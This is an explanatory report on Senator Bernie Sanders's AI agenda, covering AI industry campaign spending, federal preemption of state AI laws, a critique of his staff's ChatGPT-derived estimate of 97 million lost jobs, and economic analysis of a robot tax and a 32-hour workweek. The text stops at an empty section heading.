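# Bernie Sanders on AI, job loss and superintelligence

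## Who is Bernie Sanders, and why does he treat AI as a question of power?

Bernie Sanders is an independent US senator from Vermont who sides with the Democrats in the Senate and describes himself as a democratic socialist. He was mayor of Burlington, Vermont's largest city, in the 1980s, entered the House of Representatives in 1991 and the Senate in 2007, and sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020. Throughout that time he has made much the same complaint, that a small number of very rich people take most of the economy's gains and then use the money to steer the government. In December 2010 he held the Senate floor for more than eight and a half hours to protest a deal that extended tax cuts for the wealthy. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, recalls that the speech made him a national figure but that the deal still became law a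 week later.

Sanders added AI to this list of grievances in 2025. Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’* that, in a February 2026 talk at Stanford University, Sanders called AI and robotics "neither good nor bad" and said the question was whether a handful of billionaires or the general public would benefit.

### What his committee seat lets him do

Much of his AI work has come out of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), which handles labor law, among other issues. Sanders chaired the committee in 2023 and 2024. When Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, he became the committee's ranking member, the minority's senior member. A ranking member has a staff and can publish reports, write letters and question witnesses, but the chair decides which hearings to hold and which bills come to a vote. So his output since then has been a staff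 report, speeches, open letters and bills that did not advance.

That should change somewhat in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, and Gioino expects Sanders to return as chair, which would let him hold hearings and call AI executives to testify about layoffs. He could not use the post to push through his main AI bill, because that bill has been in the Commerce Committee since September 2026.

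### From wages to power

Sanders's argument starts with how workers have fared since 1973. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), the Senate HELP Committee minority staff report that opened his AI campaign, says that output per hour of work has risen 150% since then and corporate profits more than 370%, while the average worker's weekly pay, after inflation, has fallen by nearly $30. Sanders sees these figures as showing what happens when technology makes workers more productive and nobody obliges employers to share the gains.

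The numbers come from federal statistics, but economists have long argued over comparisons of this kind. The pay series covers production and nonsupervisory employees and counts only cash wages, so it omits health insurance and pension contributions, which have grown as a share of employers' spending on staff. It also measures weekly pay, and the average week in the series is about three hours shorter than in 1973; hourly pay has risen slightly. The small fall in weekly pay becomes a rise when adjusted with the Federal Reserve's preferred price index instead of the consumer price index, which shows more inflation since the 1970s. The economist Martin Feldstein, in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?* (2008), counted benefits as pay, adjusted both pay and output with the same price index, and found that the two had grown at about the same rate from 1970 to 2006.

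Feldstein was measuring average pay, though, and high earners pull an average up. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions, looked at the worker in the middle in *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015). They counted benefits too, and still found that this worker's hourly compensation rose only about 9% between 1973 and 2014, while productivity rose about 72%. The claim that pay has fallen is therefore fragile, and the claim that typical pay has lagged far behind productivity is much sturdier. Sanders's argument only needs the second. (The profit figure also flatters his case. It is a total for the whole economy, and the number of US jobs has roughly doubled since 1973, so profits per job rose by something like 130%.)

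Sanders's next concern is who controls AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech of February 25, Sanders (2026) named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel as the people pushing the technology, and said that four companies would spend about $670 billion on data centers that year. He does not believe they are doing it for the 60% of Americans who, by his count, live paycheck to paycheck. The list is a little odd, since none of the five runs OpenAI or Anthropic, the two developers at the center of the race, and pension funds and ordinary savers own shares in several of the other big firms. But control of those firms is more concentrated than share ownership.

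From this he infers that the owners will keep the gains. According to Gambino, technology executives reply that AI will raise productivity and create new kinds of work, as earlier inventions did. Sanders answers mostly with the executives' own words. In the February speech he quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing AI as a "general labor substitute for humans", and OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to building systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A truck driver who loses a job can retrain as a programmer only if programming jobs still exist. The history of inventions creating new jobs is decent evidence against Sanders if AI replaces only particular tasks, but much weaker evidence if Amodei is right and AI can do nearly any job.

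Sanders concludes that the people who own AI will also write its rules unless Congress acts. In a December 2025 Senate speech covered by Common Dreams, he asked, "Who will be in charge of the transformation into an AI world?" One can accept most of this argument and still reject his remedies. Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley, shared the Stanford stage with him and warned of a "new gilded age" under tech billionaires, but he opposes a moratorium on data centers and wants to steer the technology instead.

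### AI money in the 2026 elections

Sanders points to campaign money as evidence that the owners are already shaping the rules. Most of it moves through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they stay independent of candidates. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by the Campaign Legal Center, which favors tighter campaign finance law, puts gifts from AI developers, executives and investors ahead of the midterms at over $180 million. That total includes "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors.

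The biggest network is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 and wants light regulation. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, has heavy backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. In a Democratic primary in New York City in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to another candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

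Sanders tends to overstate campaign spending. In May 2026, his office said in *Sanders, Lee to Introduce Bill to Abolish Super PACs* that AI, crypto and pro-Israel super PACs had already spent over half a billion dollars that primary season. Two months later, The Nation (2026) went through federal election records and found a little more than $180 million from the same three interests. On October 13, Sanders (2026) wrote online that the AI industry had spent over $200 million between 2024 and 2026. The tracker that Stan cites shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate races. Sanders's figure is much closer to what the industry gave than to what its super PACs spent on congressional races, although the tracker's total leaves out state elections and lobbying.

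The money bought little in the elections themselves. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, after a primary season in which the two networks spent $50.7 million. Their largest investment in a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted $250 million in combined crypto and AI money and concluded that most of what was spent on races it could have swung went to losing candidates.

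However, political groups can gain influence without winning elections. White points out that much of the crypto groups' influence over Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, and the AI networks copied the crypto model. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI industry's gifts around President Trump's 2025 inauguration had already won it favorable policies, which would be a more direct benefit than anything the midterms produced. But an administration friendly to business might have favored AI companies without the gifts.

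The companies have mostly distanced themselves from the political spending. OpenAI wrote in a blog post that no outside political group speaks for it, and Brockman described his gift as personal. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in June that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First also complicates Sanders's account, because a large share of the industry's money went to candidates who want more regulation. Sanders could fairly respond that AI companies were then paying for both sides of the argument over how to regulate them.

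Sanders's own remedy is to take super PACs out of politics. The bill he announced in May with Representative Summer Lee would cap a person's contribution to a super PAC at $5,000. In November the Democratic Party adopted rules requiring its 2028 presidential candidates to reject super PAC money. Common Dreams' *'Expand Those Restrictions,' Says Sanders* (2026) reports that he asked the party to extend the rules to House and Senate primaries.

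### Who gets to make the rules

The dispute over federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, best fits his theory. Congress has passed no broad AI law, so states have written most of the existing rules. Leading the Future's central aim is to replace them with a single national rulebook.

On July 1, 2025, Sanders joined a 99–1 Senate vote to strike from Trump's budget bill a provision that pressed states to stop enforcing AI laws for ten years. Later that month, the administration published an AI Action Plan that called for steering federal AI funds away from states with "burdensome" rules. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff objected that this would punish states for protecting workers. By November, Republicans in Congress were trying again to block states from enforcing AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI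 laws*.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified California as the state with the most to lose, since it had enacted more AI regulations than any other. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the legal objection from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil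 liberties group, that neither a president nor the commission has the authority to cancel a state law.

The case for a single national standard is serious. A developer releases the same model in all fifty states, and complying with fifty sets of rules costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs Google. A big state can also end up setting policy for the others, because companies will build to its requirements. Trump's order made versions of both points. Sanders cannot really object to national rules in principle, since his own bills would impose ones far stricter than any state's. He objects to replacing state rules with a weaker federal rule or none at all, and to the industry's role in that change.

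As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI rules, and states have kept legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found them increasingly doing so six months after the order. Colorado did weaken its AI law in May, while facing suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve other state laws, including protections for minors. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which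 any state law more protective than the federal one survives. That would meet most of Sanders's objection but give up much of what the industry wants, because companies would still face different rules in different states.

### From jobs to superintelligence

Over fourteen months, the focus of Sanders's campaign moved from work to human control of AI. In this report, superintelligence means AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Sanders uses the word for a future system that people might be unable to control, but since an executive order of September 29, 2026, federal agencies under the Trump administration have used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, including the chatbots people already have on their phones.

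The fear was there early. Sanders, in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, a newspaper column from late 2025, already warned that such a system could replace humans in controlling the planet. What changed was how much he asked Congress to do about it:

- October 2025: his staff estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years.
- December 2025: he calls for a halt to new AI data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs.
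- March 2026: he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to impose that halt, a date Sanders, in *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology*, gives.
- August 2026: he asks the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, in a letter that Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026) describes.
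- September 2026: he and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- December 2, 2026: he calls AI a national emergency in the Senate, which has no legal effect, and plans to bring the bill back in January.

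## How did his staff arrive at nearly 100 million lost jobs, and does the figure hold up?

Sanders opened his AI campaign with the estimate of nearly 100 million lost jobs, which his staff produced with ChatGPT and described in about a page of their October 2025 report. They asked the chatbot how much of each American job machines could do within ten years, then counted that share of the job's workers as replaced. The result is a rough guide to how much of today's work machines might be able to do by 2035, but a poor forecast of how many people will lose their jobs.

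### From task ratings to 97 million

The raw material was O*NET, a catalogue sponsored by the Labor Department that breaks each occupation down into tasks. For workers in a casino's cashier cage, for instance, one task is cashing checks for patrons. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff found detailed task lists for 774 occupations. These held 15,638 tasks, of which O*NET labels 11,905 as core to the job and 3,733 as supplemental. The staff then took four steps:

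1. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to put each task in one of four classes: not automatable in the next ten years, automatable with a human in the loop, partially automatable, or fully automatable. Robots and other machines counted, as well as software.
2. They combined the ratings into one score per occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.
3. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced.
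4. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

The staff did not publish the number they gave each class or the formula for the third step, so this example uses invented values. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, two core tasks and one supplemental task. The model rates one core task fully automatable (score 1), the other partially automatable (0.5) and the supplemental task not automatable (0). With core tasks counting double, the occupation's score is (2 + 1 + 0) / 5, or 60%. If the share of workers displaced equals the score, 60,000 count as replaced. The result depends on the unpublished numbers. If "partially" were worth 0.25, the same ratings would give 50%, or 10,000 fewer lost jobs.

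Some of the real results:

| Occupation | Share replaced | Jobs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 89% | 3,310,372 |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 2,462,167 |
| Accountants and auditors | 64% | 992,214 |
| Software developers | 54% | 920,265 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 47% | 1,031,940 |
| Registered nurses | 40% | 1,309,563 |

The staff's model projected that machines would replace 97 million jobs. That is about 58% of US employment in 2023, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the most job growth* lists as 167.8 million.

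The staff appear to have counted at least one group of workers twice. The bureau treats home health aides and personal care aides as a single category of 3.96 million people. The staff listed them separately, with 1,574,601 jobs lost among the first (40%) and 973,098 among the second (25%). Dividing either number by its percentage gives about 3.9 million, so they seem to have applied both percentages to the whole category. That would inflate the total by between 1 million and 1.6 million jobs. The error would be small relative to 97 million, but the staff could have found it by checking the twenty occupations in the report's own table.

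### Why automating tasks is different from eliminating jobs

Task exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. The staff's third step turns exposure into job loss, and the idea behind it is reasonable. If machines really could do 60% of the work in the invented occupation, 40,000 people could produce what 100,000 produced before, and employers could lay off the other 60,000.

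That would happen only if three things were true. First, each task's weight would have to match its share of working time, but the staff's method gives a core task done once a month the same weight as one that fills the day. Second, nearly every employer would have to adopt the technology within ten years, whatever it costs. Third, customers would have to buy no more of the product when it gets cheaper. In the example, each remaining worker produces 2.5 times as much as before, so if lower prices led customers to buy 2.5 times as much, all 100,000 workers would keep their jobs. An increase that large seems far-fetched for hamburgers but less so for software.

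The total also does not account for new jobs. The staff said AI could take those too, but they did not model this.

The research his staff cited as a precedent was more careful. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues asked whether access to a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering quality. Their main measure counted a task fully if a chatbot alone could do this, and at half weight if someone would first have to build extra software. By that measure, 19% of US workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed. The share was only 3% when they counted the chatbot alone, and as much as 49% when they gave full weight to tasks that needed software not yet built.

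Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate workers AI would help from workers it would replace, or forecast adoption. They treated human ratings as their primary results and used GPT-4's ratings alongside them. They admitted that ignoring the relative importance of tasks produced odd results, such as a fairly high exposure score for barbers. Sanders's staff kept the double weight for core tasks but dropped the human raters, looked ten years ahead, included every other kind of machine as well as AI, and treated the score as a measure of displaced workers.

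Including machines other than language models changes which workers are at risk. In *GPTs are GPTs*, better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, whereas the staff's largest losses are in fast food, warehouses and shops. By a rough sort, about half of the losses among their top twenty occupations are in physical jobs such as stocking shelves, cleaning and nursing. Much of the forecast, which many people took to be about ChatGPT, therefore depends on robots that employers have to buy, install and maintain at each site.

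### How much depends on the chatbot

GPT-4.1 was one of several models the staff could have asked, and the choice may have mattered a great deal. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models identical tasks and the scoring rules from *GPTs are GPTs*. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models on individual tasks fell as low as 57%. Accountants, whom the staff put at 64% replaced, were one of the disputed cases: Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes Claude 4.5 rating them as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 ranking them much lower. If GPT-4.1 happened to sit at the top of a spread that wide, the most conservative model would have produced a total of about 27 million. (This is only an illustration, since the staff used different classes and nobody has rerun their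 exercise with other models.)

A clear rubric may partly solve this problem by bringing chatbots' answers closer together, although they could all still be wrong. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric to score how well AI could learn each task. Three newer models gave average scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1, and they largely agreed on which occupations ranked highest.

Even a single model's ratings can vary. Eloundou and colleagues warned that GPT-4's ratings shifted with the wording and order of the prompt. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) cites a British government skills classification in which repeated runs of the same prompts produced significantly different scores, and officials had to revise their procedure. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) took the standard precautions of averaging the ratings of eight models and comparing a random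 sample with human ratings. Sanders's staff did not describe any reruns, second model or human check.

They also could not have tested the ratings against what happened, because the ten years had only begun. That matters because an older ranking of what machines could do turned out to be a bad guide to hiring at both of its extremes. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025), a response from the pro-technology think tank ITIF, gives insurance underwriters as the occupation they thought most at risk and recreational therapists as the safest. By the end of 2021, employment of underwriters had grown 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists had fallen 8.9%. Two occupations out of several hundred are hardly a fair sample, and Frey and Osborne allowed a decade or two for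 their forecast.

### The critics and the replies

The day after the report was published, Pethokoukis (2025) objected in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic* that the staff had assumed that if AI could do 60–70% of a job's tasks, 60–70% of its workers would lose their jobs. He conceded that he might have misread the method because its description was unclear. His reading fits the published steps, but he could not be sure because the report omitted the formula.

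In *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argued that the model provided little information on the costs and benefits firms weigh before adopting a technology, or on how they would reassign the remaining work. He also noted that 4 million to 6 million US jobs end in a normal month, or 480 million to 720 million over a decade, so 100 million would be at most about a fifth of ordinary turnover. The first argument is good, but the second is weaker because in normal turnover employers usually hire a replacement or the worker finds a similar job elsewhere, while the staff were describing work that no longer needs a person.

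ITIF accused the staff of the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. When a firm saves on labor, the savings go to lower prices, higher wages or profits, and the people who receive them spend them on other things. This has been true of past automation, and the staff left it out of their arithmetic. But ITIF also misdescribed the staff's method. It said they ranked tasks by complexity and assumed the simpler ones would be automated first, when they had asked GPT-4.1 to rate each task directly.

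Sanders has critics on the left as well. Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, accused him in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* of repeating the AI industry's sales pitch. Scherer thinks a crash in AI investment is the bigger danger to jobs. He is right to object to using a chatbot as a labor economist. But he bases his broader doubts about the technology on evidence such as a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers by 19%, and the tools have improved a great deal since then.

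The staff anticipated some of this. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen", acknowledged ChatGPT's limitations and called the result "one potential future" in which companies push ahead aggressively. Sanders and his Senate office mostly dropped these caveats when they publicized the figure. The office's *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* gave it as "up to 97 million", which suggests a ceiling. On the same day, Sanders told Fox News readers in *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* that he feared it "may be an underestimate".

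His reason was that people who build and buy the technology had predicted worse. He and his staff cited several of them:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.
- Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said it could eliminate half of all white-collar jobs in the US within a decade.
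- Elon Musk said that "probably none of us will have a job".
- Bill Gates predicted that within a decade people would not be needed for most things, such as making products or growing food.

These people know a lot about the technology or about running large companies. Some of them also sell AI, which is worth more to investors if it can replace many office workers than if it only helps with tasks like email. Their forecasts are evidence that a very large disruption is possible, but none of them supports the specific figure of 97 million.

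The staff repeated their mistake with figures borrowed from banks and consultants. They wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted the loss of 300 million jobs worldwide. Goldman's 2023 article said that AI could "expose" the equivalent of that many jobs to automation, which refers to tasks rather than predicted job losses. McKinsey's estimate that AI and related technologies could automate activities taking up 60–70% of employees' time also describes what is technically possible.

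Sanders and his staff do not appear to have published a fuller reply to the critics or the scores needed to repeat the calculation.

### The job market since October 2025

Fourteen months later, the US has seen nothing close to mass displacement. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* put unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, 97 million lost jobs would be about 26,600 a day and would reach that total in about eight days.

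Layoff counts are a crude measure, however. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI-washing". *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) discusses this practice alongside a Yale Budget Lab report that found little sign of disruption. But layoff counts also miss companies that stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off.

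Payroll records can show that. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed several million workers through June 2026 using data from ADP, a payroll company. They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in their sample grew about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three, which left the exposed group 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace. That gap, up from 15% a year earlier, came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it was largest where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

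This is the best evidence that Sanders has a point, but economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that exposed occupations began declining before anyone was using chatbots at work, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study finding that rising interest rates fit the timing better. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs.

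Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of these objections. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when they leave out technology firms or account for remote work. They also concede that it shrinks when they control for education, that it is smaller in national surveys, and that they have not shown that AI caused it. The November 2026 paper *Will AI Replace Juniors?* still treats the question as unresolved. AI seems likely to explain some of the gap, since the pattern follows how people use AI quite closely, but probably not all of it.

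Official forecasts are far more optimistic than the staff's. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5.9 million more US jobs by 2035, for a total of 176.2 million. The bureau expects home health and personal care aides to gain 847,300 jobs, the sharpest contrast with the staff's list, and registered nurses to be among the biggest gainers too. Its projections are net of jobs lost, and they rely on how earlier technologies spread, so they would probably miss a sudden change. The staff estimated that machines would replace 83% of customer service representatives, and the evidence there is more favorable to them. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), those workers led the declines among 18 occupations that the bureau flags as exposed to AI. Employment across the group fell 0.2% in the year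 to May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%.

About a year of data can test the early part of a ten-year projection. If losses came at a steady pace, machines would be replacing about 9.7 million workers a year and exposed occupations would be shrinking fast, but those occupations were still growing in June. The fastest version of Amodei's warning, unemployment of at least 10% within a year, has also not come true, although his five-year limit runs to May 2030.

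A late surge is much harder to rule out. If annual losses doubled every year and totaled 97 million after ten years, the first year's losses would be only about 95,000, too few to notice among nearly 170 million jobs, and about half of the total would come in the tenth year. That path is extreme and would require employers to reorganize much of the economy in a few years. But AI abilities have been improving quickly, and today's employment figures would look much the same whether or not such a surge had begun. The staff gave no year-by-year forecast to compare with those figures.

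## What would Sanders do for workers, and would it work?

Sanders proposed most of his policies for workers before he became interested in AI. He called for ending fast tax write-offs for equipment in his 2020 presidential campaign, and first introduced his bill for a 32-hour week in 2024. His staff's October 2025 report included both, along with a tax on robots, as responses to the projected loss of 97 million jobs. In June 2026, he proposed giving the public half of the big AI companies.

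### A tax on robots

The Senate HELP Committee minority staff asked for a "direct excise tax" on AI and automation, with the money going to the workers affected. An excise tax is a tax on a particular good or activity, such as gasoline, but the staff gave no rate and did not specify what companies would pay it on. Sanders promised a bill in October 2025 ("Not tomorrow, but we will"), according to Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI* (2025). He does not appear to have filed one by early December 2026. The closest proposal is a House bill from August 2026, described in Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). It would fund a new federal job-creation agency by taxing large companies that sell AI, whereas a robot tax would fall on companies that use it.

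The missing details are hard to settle because gasoline can be taxed by the gallon, but automation has no standard unit. A warehouse robot replaces labor, but so do a self-checkout machine, accounting software and a dishwasher. One company may use a chatbot subscription to cut half of its support staff while another uses the same subscription to help its staff answer faster. Congress could instead tax each job a company eliminates through automation, but companies would then have a reason to blame layoffs on something else, and a start-up that never hired anyone would owe nothing.

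Ending fast write-offs is a separate proposal and much easier to carry out, because the tax code already defines them. A company normally deducts the cost of a machine over several years, but a fast write-off lets it deduct most or all of the cost at once. For a $100,000 machine, at the 21% corporate tax rate, an immediate deduction saves the company $21,000 in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years also saves $21,000, but at 5% interest those savings are worth only about $19,100 today, so the fast write-off makes the machine about $1,900 cheaper.

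The staff estimated that ending these write-offs would raise around $1.5 trillion over ten years, citing a 2020 Tax Policy Center analysis. That figure is old, and part of it is tax collected earlier rather than additional tax, since companies would still take the deductions later. The change would apply to tractors and delivery vans as well as robots.

### What economists make of taxing machines

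*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) provides the best support for taxing machines more. It estimates that US taxes take 25.5–33.5% of the return to labor, but took only about 10% of the return to equipment and software in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax law. A gap that wide can lead a company to replace a worker with a machine that is barely better, or even slightly worse, before tax. When that happens, the worker is displaced and total output barely rises.

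In their model, if other taxes stayed the same, the best automation tax would be 10.15%. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. If a worker does a job for $100, a company would no longer buy a machine that does it for $95, but would still buy one that does it for $70. Employment would rise by 1.14%, or a little under 2 million jobs at 2023 levels. That would be a real benefit, but it is about 2% of the job losses Sanders's staff projected.

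This research supports the write-off proposal more directly than the robot tax. The summary in Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* singles out scaling back immediate write-offs as a fix. If Congress could set every rate freely, Acemoglu and colleagues would tax labor at 18.22% and capital at 26.65%, which would raise employment by 4.02% and leave no reason for a separate tax on automation. A robot tax is their second-best option if Congress will not cut labor taxes. Sanders's staff asked for both higher taxes on all equipment and a robot tax, without a matching cut in labor taxes.

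Critics of this research think it undervalues machines. The Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower taxes on investment, objects that it ignores the other useful work cashiers can do once self-checkout machines replace them at the till. ITIF (2020) argued that taxing machinery more would significantly lower wage growth, because better equipment is a large part of why wages rise. The reply is that a machine that barely outperforms a worker adds little to productivity, so little productivity is lost without it. That holds in a model where the tax stops only such machines. But a flat excise tax on AI would also raise the price of very productive machines, and the staff have not explained how their tax would avoid this.

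Other economists support a small, temporary robot tax. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, put the best rate at 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero from then on. By robots they mean anything that replaces routine workers and makes other workers more productive. The tax supports the wages of routine workers who are too far into their careers to switch. Once they retire, it is no longer needed, because younger people can choose other work. Rebelo and colleagues report that Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, using a different method, also found that a small tax was best, and identified conditions under which it should fall as automation advances.

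All of this assumes that workers have other jobs to choose. Sanders fears that AI will take the non-routine jobs too, which would undermine the reason for phasing the tax out, but also much of the reason for having one. Rebelo and colleagues found that, in a version of their model where the government pays everyone a fixed sum, taxing robots made sense only while automation was partial. A tax cannot prop up wages in jobs that no longer exist, so the government would then need to raise money from whoever owns the machines and give it to everyone else.

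### A 32-hour week

Sanders's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* would lower the threshold for overtime from 40 hours a week to 32. It would drop to 38 in the first year, starting at least 180 days after the bill became law, then to 36, 34 and 32. People could still work 40 hours, but their employers would have to pay more for it. Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve, and they could not cut weekly pay or benefits to make up for the shorter week.

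Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced the 32 Hour Workweek Act on September 8, 2026. It covers only "nonexempt" employees, those legally entitled to overtime (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act*, 2026). That leaves out many office workers, the group Dario Amodei thinks AI threatens most. Only 8% of full-time salaried workers qualify for overtime based on salary alone, according to the announcement of a separate bill to widen overtime protection (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, *Takano, Adams, Sanders Reintroduce Restoring Overtime Pay Act*, 2026).

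Someone who earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week makes $25 an hour. Paying the same $1,000 for 32 hours raises the hourly rate by 25%, to $31.25. If that person keeps working 40 hours, the employer owes time and a half for the last eight, or $375, which brings the weekly pay to $1,375.

An employer could hire instead. Four people working 40 hours each now provide 160 hours for $4,000. Under the bill, five people working 32 hours each would provide the same hours for $5,000, while keeping the original four at 40 hours would cost $5,500. That gives employers a reason to hire a fifth person, although insurance and training would reduce the $500 saving. Either way, the work would cost at least 25% more unless people got more done per hour. At its average pace since 1973, US productivity takes about thirteen years to rise by 25%, but the bill allows about three and a half years.

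Supporters answer that people get more done when they work less. In a British trial in 2022, 61 companies with about 2,900 workers cut hours for six months without cutting pay. Afterwards 56 kept the policy, and those that supplied figures reported that revenue had risen slightly. Juliet Schor, a sociologist who helped lead the research, told Sanders's committee that the workers were "more energized, focused and capable", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

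The largest study so far is *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, which Wen Fan, Schor and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025. They followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries through six-month trials and compared them with 285 employees at 12 organizations that had not changed their hours. In the trial group, burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved. The benefits were larger for people whose hours fell more.

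This is decent evidence that a shorter week is good for workers, but much weaker evidence about what a law requiring one would do. The organizations volunteered, and a company that expected to lose a fifth of its output would not have joined. They also prepared by cutting meetings and other wasted time, and a well-run factory may have no such waste to cut. The outcomes in the 2025 study were employees' reports of how they felt, so they do not show whether output held up.

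Roger King of the HR Policy Association, which represents corporate personnel chiefs, told the same committee that the idea "just doesn't work in many industries". A hospital that needs one nurse at a bedside around the clock has 168 hours a week to fill. That takes 4.2 nurses working 40 hours or 5.25 working 32, even if the shorter week gives them more energy. France is a closer comparison than any of the trials because it cut the standard week by law, from 39 hours to 35, starting with larger firms in 2000. *The 35-hour workweek in France* (2008), by Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá, found that the change did not raise total employment.

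Sanders replies that American workers are over 400% more productive than when Congress set the 40-hour week in 1940, so the economy can support a shorter one. It can, but workers have already taken much of that gain as higher pay, and they would take the next several years of gains as time off. The bill also conflicts with his robot tax. It would raise the hourly cost of labor by 25%, giving companies a strong new reason to automate, and a 10% tax on automation would not cancel that out. The bill makes most sense if AI raises output per hour very quickly, since employers could then pay the same wages for fewer hours without raising prices.

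### Stock and board seats for workers

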